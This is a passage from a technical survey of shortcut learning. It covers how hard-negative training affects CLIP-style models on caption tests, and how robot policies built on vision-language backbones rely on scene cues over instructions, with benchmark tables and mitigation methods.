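SVLC trains on captions with replaced words, and DAC-LLM combines these negatives with more detailed captions from a language model. DAC-LLM was 26 points better than CLIP by the usual measure, but only 2 points better when both correct captions had to score higher than the wrong one. Its average similarity was slightly lower for reworded correct captions (0.131) than for wrong ones (0.134), whereas CLIP's was slightly higher for the reworded captions (0.229) than for the wrong ones (0.226).

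Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every edited caption was wrong. A model could therefore reduce its loss by giving any edited caption a low score, without learning which edits change the meaning. The effect varies between methods. They tested seven existing models on two kinds of edit, swaps and replacements, and brittleness was higher than CLIP's in 10 of the 14 comparisons. NegCLIP became more brittle on swaps but slightly less brittle on replacements.

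To teach the difference, they used a language model to write one hard positive for each MS-COCO caption and trained on these alongside the hard negatives. Adding the hard positives increased the share of images for which both correct captions scored higher than the incorrect one, by 2.3 percentage points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps. The improvement also depended on the kind of edit used in training. A model whose hard negatives and hard positives were all swaps scored 51.6% on replacements, while a model trained on both swaps and replacements scored 58.0%.

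### SugarCrepe++ and zero-shot accuracy

The SugarCrepe++ test (2024) adds a second correct caption to each SugarCrepe example. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a dog chasing a cat, for which "The dog is chasing a cat" and "The cat is being chased by a dog" must both outscore "The cat is chasing a dog". A model that relies on detecting small changes to a familiar sentence will tend to fail, because the wording of the second correct caption is less similar to the first than the wrong caption's is.

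They compared published ViT-B/32 models on both tests and on zero-shot classification of ImageNet.

| Model | SugarCrepe: replace | SugarCrepe++: replace | SugarCrepe++: swap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 70.5% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| SVLC-R | 78.9% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 53.7% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0% | 73.5% | 43.4% | 54.8% |

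DAC-LLM had the best score on SugarCrepe but the worst on every other benchmark in the table. It did no better than chance on the SugarCrepe++ swaps and lost 12 points on ImageNet. NegCLIP gained almost 11 points on the swaps and lost 2.4 on ImageNet. These models trained on different images and captions, so the table doesn't show how much of each change comes from the hard negatives.

Some hard-negative methods preserve zero-shot accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder on their negated captions and reported an average gain of 3.85% across eight classification datasets. Peleg and colleagues found almost no change when they tested the resulting model, CoN-CLIP, which scored 63.2% on ImageNet. But *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that, after fine-tuning on synthetic negations, some models collapsed and matched text with unrelated images.

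### CLIC

Peleg and colleagues developed a method called CLIC to keep the benefits of hard negatives without these losses. It creates training examples from pairs of unrelated photographs:

1. Put the two photographs side by side to make a single image.
2. Write four correct captions by joining sentences from the two descriptions. Two of these captions contain the same sentences in opposite orders.
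3. Make a wrong caption by swapping a word from one description with a word of the same type from the other. For example, "The horse is eating the grass. The dog is chasing the cat." becomes "The dog is eating the grass. The horse is chasing the cat."

Swapping words between the captions of different photographs also makes false negatives less likely than swapping words within one caption. For instance, swapping "onion" and "celery" in a list of salad ingredients would leave the caption true.

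CLIC trains the model to score each correct caption above the wrong one and to bring the embeddings of the two captions that differ only in sentence order closer together. Every second training step uses the ordinary CLIP loss on single photographs. CLIC updates only the text encoder.

The next table compares versions of ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on the same million LAION images with new, detailed captions. The retrieval score is how often a correct MS-COCO caption is among the top five results for an image.

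| Training | SugarCrepe++: replace | SugarCrepe++: swap | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.5% | 45.7% | 63.3% | 74.1% |
| Fine-tuned without hard negatives | 69.6% | 49.8% | 62.1% | 76.4% |
| With one hard negative per image | 66.6% | 55.0% | 60.6% | 70.4% |
| Simplified NegCLIP | 67.9% | 54.5% | 61.0% | 72.0% |
| CLIC | 75.6% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 75.9% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding one hard negative per image raised the swap score by about 5 points but lowered every other score, including retrieval by 6 points. CLIC reversed most of these losses and scored highest on both parts of SugarCrepe++. Its additional correct captions raised its replacement score but hurt retrieval until Peleg and colleagues alternated them with ordinary training.

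CLIC is better than the original CLIP at retrieval, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same captions did slightly better, so the retrieval gain probably comes from the detailed captions. On ImageNet, CLIC scores 1.6 points below the original. Its main advantage is improving caption reading with little loss on other tasks. It also raised the score on swaps from 60.6% to as much as 75.1% for CLIPS, a newer model that was already better at reading captions.

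### Improving caption reading without hard negatives

Hard negatives may not be necessary. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Hard Negatives Required* that long captions are part of the problem, because they contain so many words that a bag-of-words model can easily find the right image. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder for such a model to match, because many pictures contain a couch and something else that is red.

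Their method, C²LIP, extracts such phrases from ordinary captions and trains the model to match each one with its image. A second loss uses the phrase to pick out the relevant image patches and matches them with the phrase. This encourages the image encoder to connect "red" with the couch before it combines all the patches into one embedding. Neither addition changes how the model works after training.

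Pham and colleagues started from a SigLIP ViT-B/16. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on the same captions with only its usual loss. The retrieval score is again the share of correct matches in the top five results on MS-COCO, here averaged over image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval.

| Model | SugarCrepe: swap | SugarCrepe++: replace | SugarCrepe++: swap | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
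| Original SigLIP | 65.8% | 73.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.7% | 73.5% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 80.3% |
| C²LIP | 73.1% | 79.7% | 55.2% | 73.5% | 82.7% |

C²LIP gained 5 to 6 points on SugarCrepe++ over ordinary fine-tuning and was also better at retrieval. But it lost 2.4 points on ImageNet, so hard negatives aren't the only cause of lower zero-shot accuracy.

It isn't clear whether hard negatives are worse in this respect. Peleg and colleagues found that NegCLIP also lost 2.4 points on ImageNet, falling from the original CLIP's 63.3% to 60.9%. Pham and colleagues got the same 63.3% for CLIP but 55.7% for NegCLIP, a loss of 7.6 points. The difference between the two NegCLIP results must come from the NegCLIP model or how they tested it.

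Pham and colleagues suggest that C²LIP lost accuracy because its training emphasizes the whole scene, while a model does better on ImageNet if it ignores everything except the main object. If they are right, training a model to use more of the detail in captions could make it more sensitive to the background.

### Does reading captions better reduce reliance on backgrounds?

Training a model to distinguish "a gull chasing a duck" from "a duck chasing a gull" doesn't directly teach it to recognize a gull in a car park. A wrong caption made by swapping words, such as "a lake on a gull", mentions the same bird and background as the right one, so it gives no advantage to a model that uses the bird over one that uses the lake.

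Caption tests can also hide a background shortcut. SugarCrepe uses ordinary MS-COCO photographs, in which most objects appear in their usual surroundings, so the background may help a model choose the right caption. Peleg et al. and Pham et al. tested caption reading, retrieval and classification, but did not measure worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or the gap on CounterAnimal, so their results don't show whether the models rely less on backgrounds.

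Pham and colleagues offer one hint that C²LIP might rely less on background than SigLIP does. They compared which patches the two models attend to when given a phrase. C²LIP gave less weight to a sign in the background for "black sweater", and to the background and the cups and cans on the table for "green tablecloth". These are only two examples, and the phrase directs the model's attention. In zero-shot classification, the image encoder has no such phrase to guide it.

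For larger systems, it also matters which encoder improves. Peleg and colleagues found that training only CLIP's image encoder with CLIC raised accuracy on SugarCrepe++ swaps from 45.7% to 49.8%, while training only the text encoder raised it to 61.1%. LLaVA and robot policies built on PaliGemma don't use the contrastive model's text encoder, so they would gain nothing from the standard version of CLIC, which trains only the text encoder.

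C²LIP does change the image encoder, and Pham and colleagues tested it inside LLaVA. On the image part of SugarCrepe++, C²LIP alone averaged 69.9% and the original SigLIP alone averaged 63.5%. When LLaVA used each model's image encoder, the scores were 69.7% and 68.1%, so C²LIP's advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6.

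## How do spurious correlations show up in robot policies built on these models?

A robot policy can choose its task from the camera image and make little use of the instruction. It can learn this shortcut when each task in its training data has its own scene, camera angle or background. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from a standard simulated test, and the policy π0.5 still completed 52% of the tasks. When they asked it to do a new task in a familiar scene, it usually did the task it had learned there.

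### How robot data differ from web data

CLIP trains on captioned photographs from a huge number of people and places, but robot demonstrations usually come from a laboratory where the table, cameras and list of tasks rarely change.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measured the consequences in Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million demonstrations. They examined 27 of its sub-datasets, which different teams had recorded separately. They turned the first camera image of each demonstration into an embedding of length one, using SigLIP and DINOv2. Their measure of the diversity of a sub-dataset $D_i$ is

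$$S_{\mathrm{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the embeddings of two random demonstrations and $t=20$. The diversity is 1 if all the images are the same, and it rises as they become more varied. Only near-duplicates count for much in the average. A pair of images with a cosine similarity of 0.99 has a value of 0.67, while a pair with a similarity of 0.90 has a value of 0.02.

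Disparity measures how far apart the sub-datasets are. It uses the same formula, but with $x$ and $y$ from two different sub-datasets, averaged over all such pairs.

The OXE sub-datasets are far less diverse than common image and image-text datasets. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for variety, is several orders of magnitude less diverse. The sub-datasets also hardly overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. Most scenes are indoor tabletops, so they look broadly alike, but each sub-dataset forms its own cluster. The instructions are closer together than the images because most ask for the same few skills, such as picking up or opening something. The image therefore makes it easy to identify which sub-dataset a demonstration comes from, and so which tasks are likely.

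In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a can of Coke, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

### When the image identifies the task

*APT* (2026) shows why training may not correct this. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The conditional entropy $H(\ell\mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction still is once the image is known. If it is at most a small number $\varepsilon$, then

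$$0\leq H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\leq H(\ell\mid v)\leq\varepsilon$$

The difference in the middle is how much the instruction helps to predict the action. It equals the lowest possible loss of a policy given only the image minus that of a policy given both the image and the instruction.

If 95% of the demonstrations in one kitchen put a cup in the sink and 5% put it on a shelf, ignoring the instruction raises the loss by at most 0.20, compared with up to 0.69 if the two tasks were equally common. If the kitchen has only one task, ignoring the instruction doesn't raise the loss at all, which is the same problem CLIP had with the gull on the lake.

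### Crossing cues and instructions

A test exposes this shortcut if it recombines cues and instructions that always appeared together in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test formally. The training data pair task $T_A$ with cue $Z_A$ and task $T_B$ with cue $Z_B$, and the out-of-distribution test uses the crossed pairs $(T_A,Z_B)$ and $(T_B,Z_A)$. The crossed pairs are like the two rare groups in Waterbirds, except that they never appear in the training data.

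For the crossed trials, Gerigk and colleagues report the success rate on the instructed task and the shortcut rate, which is the share of trials in which the policy attempts the task that the cue suggests. No trial counts towards both, and the remaining trials are other kinds of failure.

In one experiment, a real two-armed robot learned to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left. The demonstrations with the purple cup also had a blue towel in the background. A variant of SmolVLA, a small open policy, succeeded in every trial with the familiar pairings and in none of the crossed trials, where its shortcut rate was 100%. Without the towel, the cup's colour was the only cue, and the shortcut rate was 17.5%. Each result comes from a single trained copy of the policy, but the towel was clearly the stronger cue.

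### Diversity and fragmentation in controlled experiments

Xing and colleagues had earlier run crossed tests with the camera angle as the cue in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. Their training data had two parts, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions. They compared π0, the smaller VLA MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no instruction.

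When the camera angles varied little within each part and differed greatly between the parts, the policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the crossed tests. Varying the angles more within each part, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three policies rely less on the shortcut. The policies stopped attempting the wrong task before they could do the right one. Varying the object positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which received no instruction that it could use in place of the camera angle.

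A formula describes how strongly the task $u$ and the camera angle $v$ are linked in such data. For two equally large parts with no tasks or angles in common, the normalized mutual information is

$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and angles within each part. With one task and one angle in each part, $C=0$ and the link has its maximum strength of 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each part, $C=8$ and the strength is 1/3. But the mutual information $I(u,v)$ is one bit in both cases, because the angle still identifies the part. Variety makes the angle less useful for choosing between tasks, but only overlap between the parts removes the link.

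A test on a real robot arm shows how effective a little overlap between demonstrations can be. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations with two objects, each recorded from its own camera angle, then tried two ways of connecting the angles. Human raters scored how strongly the policy followed the shortcut.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on crossed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own angle | 0.60 | 20% |
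| With generated images from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object recorded from both angles | 0 | 75% |

The third object helped even though the first two still appeared from only one angle each. Each angle now had two tasks, so the policy needed the instruction to choose between them. If the tasks at each angle were equally common, the link between task and angle fell from 1 to 0.4.

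Extra variety can also reduce performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, MiniVLA's success rate on the crossed tests fell to zero.

When collecting new demonstrations is too expensive, editing existing ones can help. Swapping objects between the images of two sub-datasets lowered the shortcut score on a real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a carefully chosen mix of real videos and generated ones with new backgrounds and lighting improved success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54%. Too many generated videos made training less stable.

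### Success without instructions

LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, which vary the position of the objects (Spatial), the objects (Object), the goal (Goal) and the sequence of steps (Long). Fang and colleagues tested three policies on the suites with and without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
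| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | Yes | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 | No | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0.5 | No | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

All ten tasks in the Goal suite use the same scene, so the image doesn't show which task to do. In the other suites, the scene is often enough to identify the task. When given an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored about 10% on Goal, which is what a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. π0 depended more on the instruction, but its low scores without one don't prove that it understood the words, because an empty instruction is also unfamiliar input.

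A policy that is given instructions can also score well on LIBERO without understanding them. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, trained a small network (90 million parameters) that had no language encoder and received a task number in place of the instruction. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four LIBERO suites, close to the best published results.

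Policies do still seem to use some of the language in their instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions of recorded LIBERO demonstrations and measured how this affected the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia. Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had a large effect, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had relatively little. The policies may be using the scene to determine which object to handle and the instruction to determine the direction.

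### New instructions in familiar scenes

A stricter test keeps the scene but changes the task. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to do this, with 50 new tasks in LIBERO's layouts. Some tasks involve objects that were only in the background during training, and others add objects that were absent from fine-tuning. The table shows averages over LIBERO-CF's four suites.

| Policy | Touches the requested object | Completes the requested task | Completes the old task instead |
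|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three did the old task far more often than the requested one. In one suite, Fang and colleagues also removed the object that the policy had learned to pick up in each scene. The policies then touched the requested object in an average of 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and their success rate rose from 20% to 40%. They had apparently been reaching for the familiar object instead, although the less cluttered scene may also have helped.

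### Correcting the action

Fang and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the policy. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, predicts each movement twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\mathrm{CAG}}=a_{\mathrm{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\mathrm{with}}-a_{\mathrm{without}})$$

At $\omega=1$ this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the arm would move 10 mm towards the familiar object without an instruction and 4 mm with one. At $\omega=1.5$ it moves only 1 mm towards the familiar object, and at $\omega=2$ it moves 2 mm the other way, towards the requested object. The method can't help if the instruction doesn't change the prediction, and a large $\omega$ makes the movements less accurate. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

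The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy or from a second one trained only on images. With the second policy, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of the LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. It still did the old task in 36.2% of trials. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

The correction raised π0.5's success rate on a real robot arm by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also measured how much a few extra demonstrations would help by training π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and up to two of each other task. The table gives total successes on four of the other tasks, with ten trials each.

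| Demonstrations of each other task | π0.5 | π0.5 with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations without the correction did about as well as one with it. The experiment is small, but it suggests that very few demonstrations can be enough to break the correlation in the data. The correction, by contrast, nearly doubles the memory the policy needs and increases prediction time from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

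Amplifying the instruction's influence can also strengthen a different shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that respond to an instruction by repeating a familiar movement or going to a familiar location, even if the object is somewhere else. Its method therefore amplifies only the part of the instruction's influence that passes through the image.

### Changes of camera, lighting, background and layout

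*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether policies trained on the original LIBERO can cope with changed conditions. The benchmark has 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates. The figures for π0.5 and the CogACT2 policy come from *CogACT2* (2026).

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
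| Camera view | 56.4% | 13.8% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9% | 6.0% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 58.8% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 85.0% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Background | 93.3% | 81.4% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 79.0% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 68.9% | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| All variants | 69.6% | 53.6% | 84.4% | 94.6% |

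The older policies had the most trouble with a new camera view or starting position. Current policies handle both much better, and new backgrounds hardly affect them. More varied training data can help a lot with some of these changes. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its score for new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score for new starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

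Policies have had more trouble following new instructions. LIBERO-Pro, another extension of LIBERO, includes tests with a changed target or goal. On these tests, π0.5 succeeded in 25.3% of trials and CogACT2 in 33.5%, although both scored above 95% when the instruction was only reworded. In an extreme case from 2025, Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies often still went for the original object.

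A policy can do well on LIBERO-Plus and still rely on a shortcut, because most of the benchmark's changes leave the scene recognizable and keep its usual task. π0.5 scored 94.1% with new backgrounds but completed only 13.2% of the requested tasks in LIBERO-CF.

### Shortcuts, unfamiliar images and poor motor skill

A low score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't prove that a policy has a shortcut either. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the changes go beyond the training data, so a policy may score low because it generalizes poorly. For example, a new camera angle may make it harder for the policy to judge where things are, even though the angle doesn't suggest a different task.

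The shortcut rate helps distinguish these explanations. In Gerigk and colleagues' crossed test with the largest difference in camera angle, π0 never succeeded and had a shortcut rate of 99%. SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in only 10% of trials but had a shortcut rate of zero. It had succeeded in 62% of trials with the familiar pairings, so the unfamiliar combinations clearly lowered its success rate, but they did not make it attempt the other task.

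Some failures come from poor motor skill. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar objects from their scenes, π0 touched the requested object in 92.7% of trials but completed the task in only 51.1%. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) found the same weakness in general-purpose AI agents that control a robot directly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven agents tested, was very good at identifying the right object but scored only 45 out of 100 overall because it was less reliable at carrying out harder tasks.

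Policies can fail for different reasons when objects are moved. For many of the policies that Fei and colleagues tested, adding unrelated objects to a scene had little effect on performance, while moving the target caused a large drop. They concluded that the policies had memorized where the target was. But *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes a 21-point drop in its own policy to the action expert, which had trouble adapting its movements to new positions. To distinguish these explanations, a test would have to record whether the arm goes to the target's old position or heads for the new one and fumbles.

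The cleanest tests of instruction-following change only the instruction. *CogACT2* introduces one, RoboTwin-Instr, in which trials with different instructions start from the same image and robot position. The CogACT2 policy succeeded in every trial that asked it to either press or lift a stapler, and in 82.5% of trials that named an object to lift. It succeeded in only 63.1% of trials where it had to choose between two objects by a property such as colour or size, although a policy that ignored the instruction could be right about half the time.

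### Pretraining or robot demonstrations?

Some shortcuts can only come from robot demonstrations. Captioned photographs contain no robot movements, so a backbone can't learn from them that a camera angle goes with a particular task. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, Diffusion Policy learned the camera shortcut without a vision-language backbone, so the demonstrations were enough to produce it.

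Policies can also learn spurious links between words and movements. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" always went with a downward movement in training, and a policy could still move down when the red object was at the top. A policy can also use its own previous movements as a cue. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes grippers that close on nothing and then lift anyway, because closing always came before lifting in the successful demonstrations.

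A robot policy could also pick up links between objects and their surroundings from pretraining. For example, CLIP recognized can openers better next to cans, so a robot with a similar encoder might fail to find a can opener lying on its own. The crossed tests don't measure this effect of pretraining, because the demonstrations paired the cues with the tasks.

Pretraining can also give a policy abilities that the fine-tuning demonstrations then obscure. Fang and colleagues asked a real robot running π0.5 to handle a cube and a basketball, neither of which had appeared in fine-tuning. It succeeded in 50% of trials with the cube and 60% with the basketball. In four of its five failures with the cube, it followed behaviour learned in fine-tuning. It could evidently recognize the cube, so better object recognition in the backbone might not have prevented those four failures.

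## Does a more robust vision-language backbone make a more robust robot policy?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether removing a shortcut from a backbone makes a robot policy built on it less likely to follow shortcuts. Indirect evidence suggests that the backbone matters, but that better scores on image and language tests often don't lead to better robot performance. Robot training also changes the backbone, and may undo an earlier improvement.

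### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would compare policies that differ only in whether their backbone had hard-negative training:

1. Make three copies of one contrastive model. Leave the first unchanged, fine-tune the second with hard negatives, and fine-tune the third on the same images and captions without hard negatives.
2. Build a policy on each copy's image encoder, using the same language model, action expert, robot demonstrations and training settings.
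3. Run crossed trials, which combine cues and instructions that never occurred together in training, and record the success rate and the shortcut rate. Run trials with the familiar pairings too, to check that each policy can do the tasks at all.
4. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds.
5. Test the image encoders on photographs again after robot training, to see whether the improvement survived.

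The third copy is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning often accounts for much of the gain that researchers report for hard negatives. Without this copy, there would be no way to tell whether a better policy came from the hard negatives or only from extra training on good captions.

Hard negatives might help with a spurious cue that the backbone learned from web images, such as the cans that usually surround a can opener. They are less likely to help with a cue that exists only in the robot data, such as a camera angle that always appears with one task. Even a backbone that recognizes every object still encodes the camera angle, so the policy could use the angle instead of the instruction. A good test would include both kinds of cue.

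No study published by December 2026 seems to have made this comparison. Researchers have instead swapped one backbone for another, trained backbones on other skills, or compared many image encoders under the same policy.

### Swapping the backbone

Gerigk and colleagues came closest to answering this in October 2026, by training policies with different backbones on the same demonstrations. They used two LIBERO tasks in which the robot picks up a bowl, from a different place in each task. Each task was filmed from its own camera angle, and they varied how far apart the angles were. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl position when it first closed.

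The study compared seven policies: π0, π0.5, SmolVLA and four variants of SmolVLA. One variant kept SmolVLA's backbone, SmolVLM2, but started with an untrained action expert. The other three replaced SmolVLM2 with SmolVLM1 (its predecessor), PaliGemma or Qwen2.5-VL.

Among the SmolVLA variants, the PaliGemma version was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general vision-language benchmarks, but the policy built on it had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate. Size didn't predict robustness either, since SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5 but took no shortcuts.

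The table shows average shortcut rates over three training runs. The LIBERO column shows the rates for the largest difference in camera angle. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the cue was the background colour, which was brown when the robot had to put a cube on the left and white when it had to put it on the right.

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% |
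| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 17% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with the SmolVLM1 backbone | 45% | 100% |
| π0 | 99% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the backbone affects how readily a policy learns shortcuts. But SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0% in RoboTwin, while the version with the same backbone and an untrained action expert had a rate of 100%. Earlier training on robot data was enough to make that difference.

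An action expert trained with one backbone may not work well with another, so swapping backbones could also lose some of the benefit of SmolVLA's robot pretraining. The fairest comparison may therefore be between SmolVLM1 and the version of SmolVLA with an untrained action expert. In LIBERO, these two models' shortcut rates differed by 28 points, but the rates also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 26 and 28 points. In RoboTwin, the rates didn't differ.

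SmolVLA took no shortcuts, but it succeeded at the right task in only 10% of the crossed trials in LIBERO and 5% in RoboTwin. Each dataset had only two tasks, and a policy trained on hundreds might behave differently.

### Measuring a shortcut without running the robot

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in the policy's internal activity. They took the final-layer vectors from which the policy produces its movements and averaged them to get one vector, $h(x)$, for each crossed case $x$. They then compared it with two reference vectors from familiar cases. The vector $c_{\mathrm{task}}$ comes from the familiar case with the same instruction, and $c_{\mathrm{cue}}$ from the familiar case with the same visual cue. The action margin is

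$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\mathrm{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\mathrm{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\mathrm{task}}-c_{\mathrm{cue}}\rVert}$$

The margin is −1 if the crossed case produces the same vector as the instructed task, +1 if it produces the same vector as the task that the cue suggests, and 0 if it is equally far from both. The calculation uses only the first camera image of each demonstration, so it doesn't require running the policy.

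Across 21 cases (seven policies, each at three camera settings), the action margin and the shortcut rate had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.83. Ignoring ties, this means that the two measures put about 92% of pairs of cases in the same order. The 21 cases aren't independent, though, because each policy appears three times. Measuring the action margin also requires a policy already trained on the robot data, so it can't be used to choose a backbone before that training.

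To find where the shortcut arises in π0, SmolVLA and the SmolVLM1 version, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action expert's attention to one kind of input in one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. In all three models, visual input in the early layers moved the action vectors towards the task that the cue suggested. In SmolVLA, the instruction then moved them back towards the right task in later layers. This correction was weak or reversed in the policies that took shortcuts.

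If this holds more generally, a policy can be robust even if its image encoder represents the cue. It needs later layers that give the instruction more weight, and fine-tuning the image encoder on hard negatives wouldn't directly train those layers.

### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues used this result to design a training method called task scrubbing. A small classifier tries to identify the task from the average of the visual vectors, while the policy's visual pathway learns to make that harder. The classifier minimizes its own error, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$. A step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the visual pathway, which therefore trains on

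$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{action}}-w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{action}}$ is the usual loss for predicting movements and $w$ sets the strength of the scrubbing. SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone frozen, so Gerigk and colleagues added a small trainable adapter to its visual input.

The next table shows success rates before and after scrubbing in LIBERO, again with the largest difference in camera angle.

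| Policy | Crossed, before | Crossed, after | Familiar, before | Familiar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 73% | 62% | 74% |
| SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 4% | 64% | 37% | 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 26% | 50% | 44% |
| π0 | 0% | 48% | 70% | 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 28% | 66% | 45% |

Scrubbing reduced the shortcut rate to zero for every policy in the table except π0.5. For π0.5, it worked in two of three training runs, but the shortcut rate stayed at about 90% in the third. SmolVLA improved by 63 points even though it had no shortcut to remove, so scrubbing must also have helped it carry out the right task in an unfamiliar combination.

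The method also worked on a real robot. In the experiment with the coloured cups and the blue towel, the SmolVLM1 version's success rate on crossed trials rose from 0% to 100%. This result comes from a single trained copy of each policy and 40 crossed trials.

The cue remains in the visual vectors after scrubbing. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but a new linear classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues think that the visual signal for the task keeps changing during training, which makes the instruction more reliable. Forcing the policy to pay less attention to the image was less effective than scrubbing, leaving shortcut rates of 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5.

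These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ for each policy partly by the policy's success on crossed trials, which someone who didn't know the cue couldn't run. The results still show that researchers can remove a shortcut while training the policy, without first finding a better backbone. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, which shapes the predictive representation that the policy uses to control the robot.

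### Training a backbone on other skills first

Hard-negative fine-tuning is one of many ways to improve a backbone before robot training. *VLM4VLA* tested several others. It turned nine generative vision-language models into policies by adding the same small network to each, which added less than 1% to the parameter count. It then trained and tested the policies in three simulators: Calvin, where a policy attempts five tasks in a row in a room that looks different from the training rooms; SimplerEnv, which imitates a real robot set-up; and LIBERO, using its Long suite.

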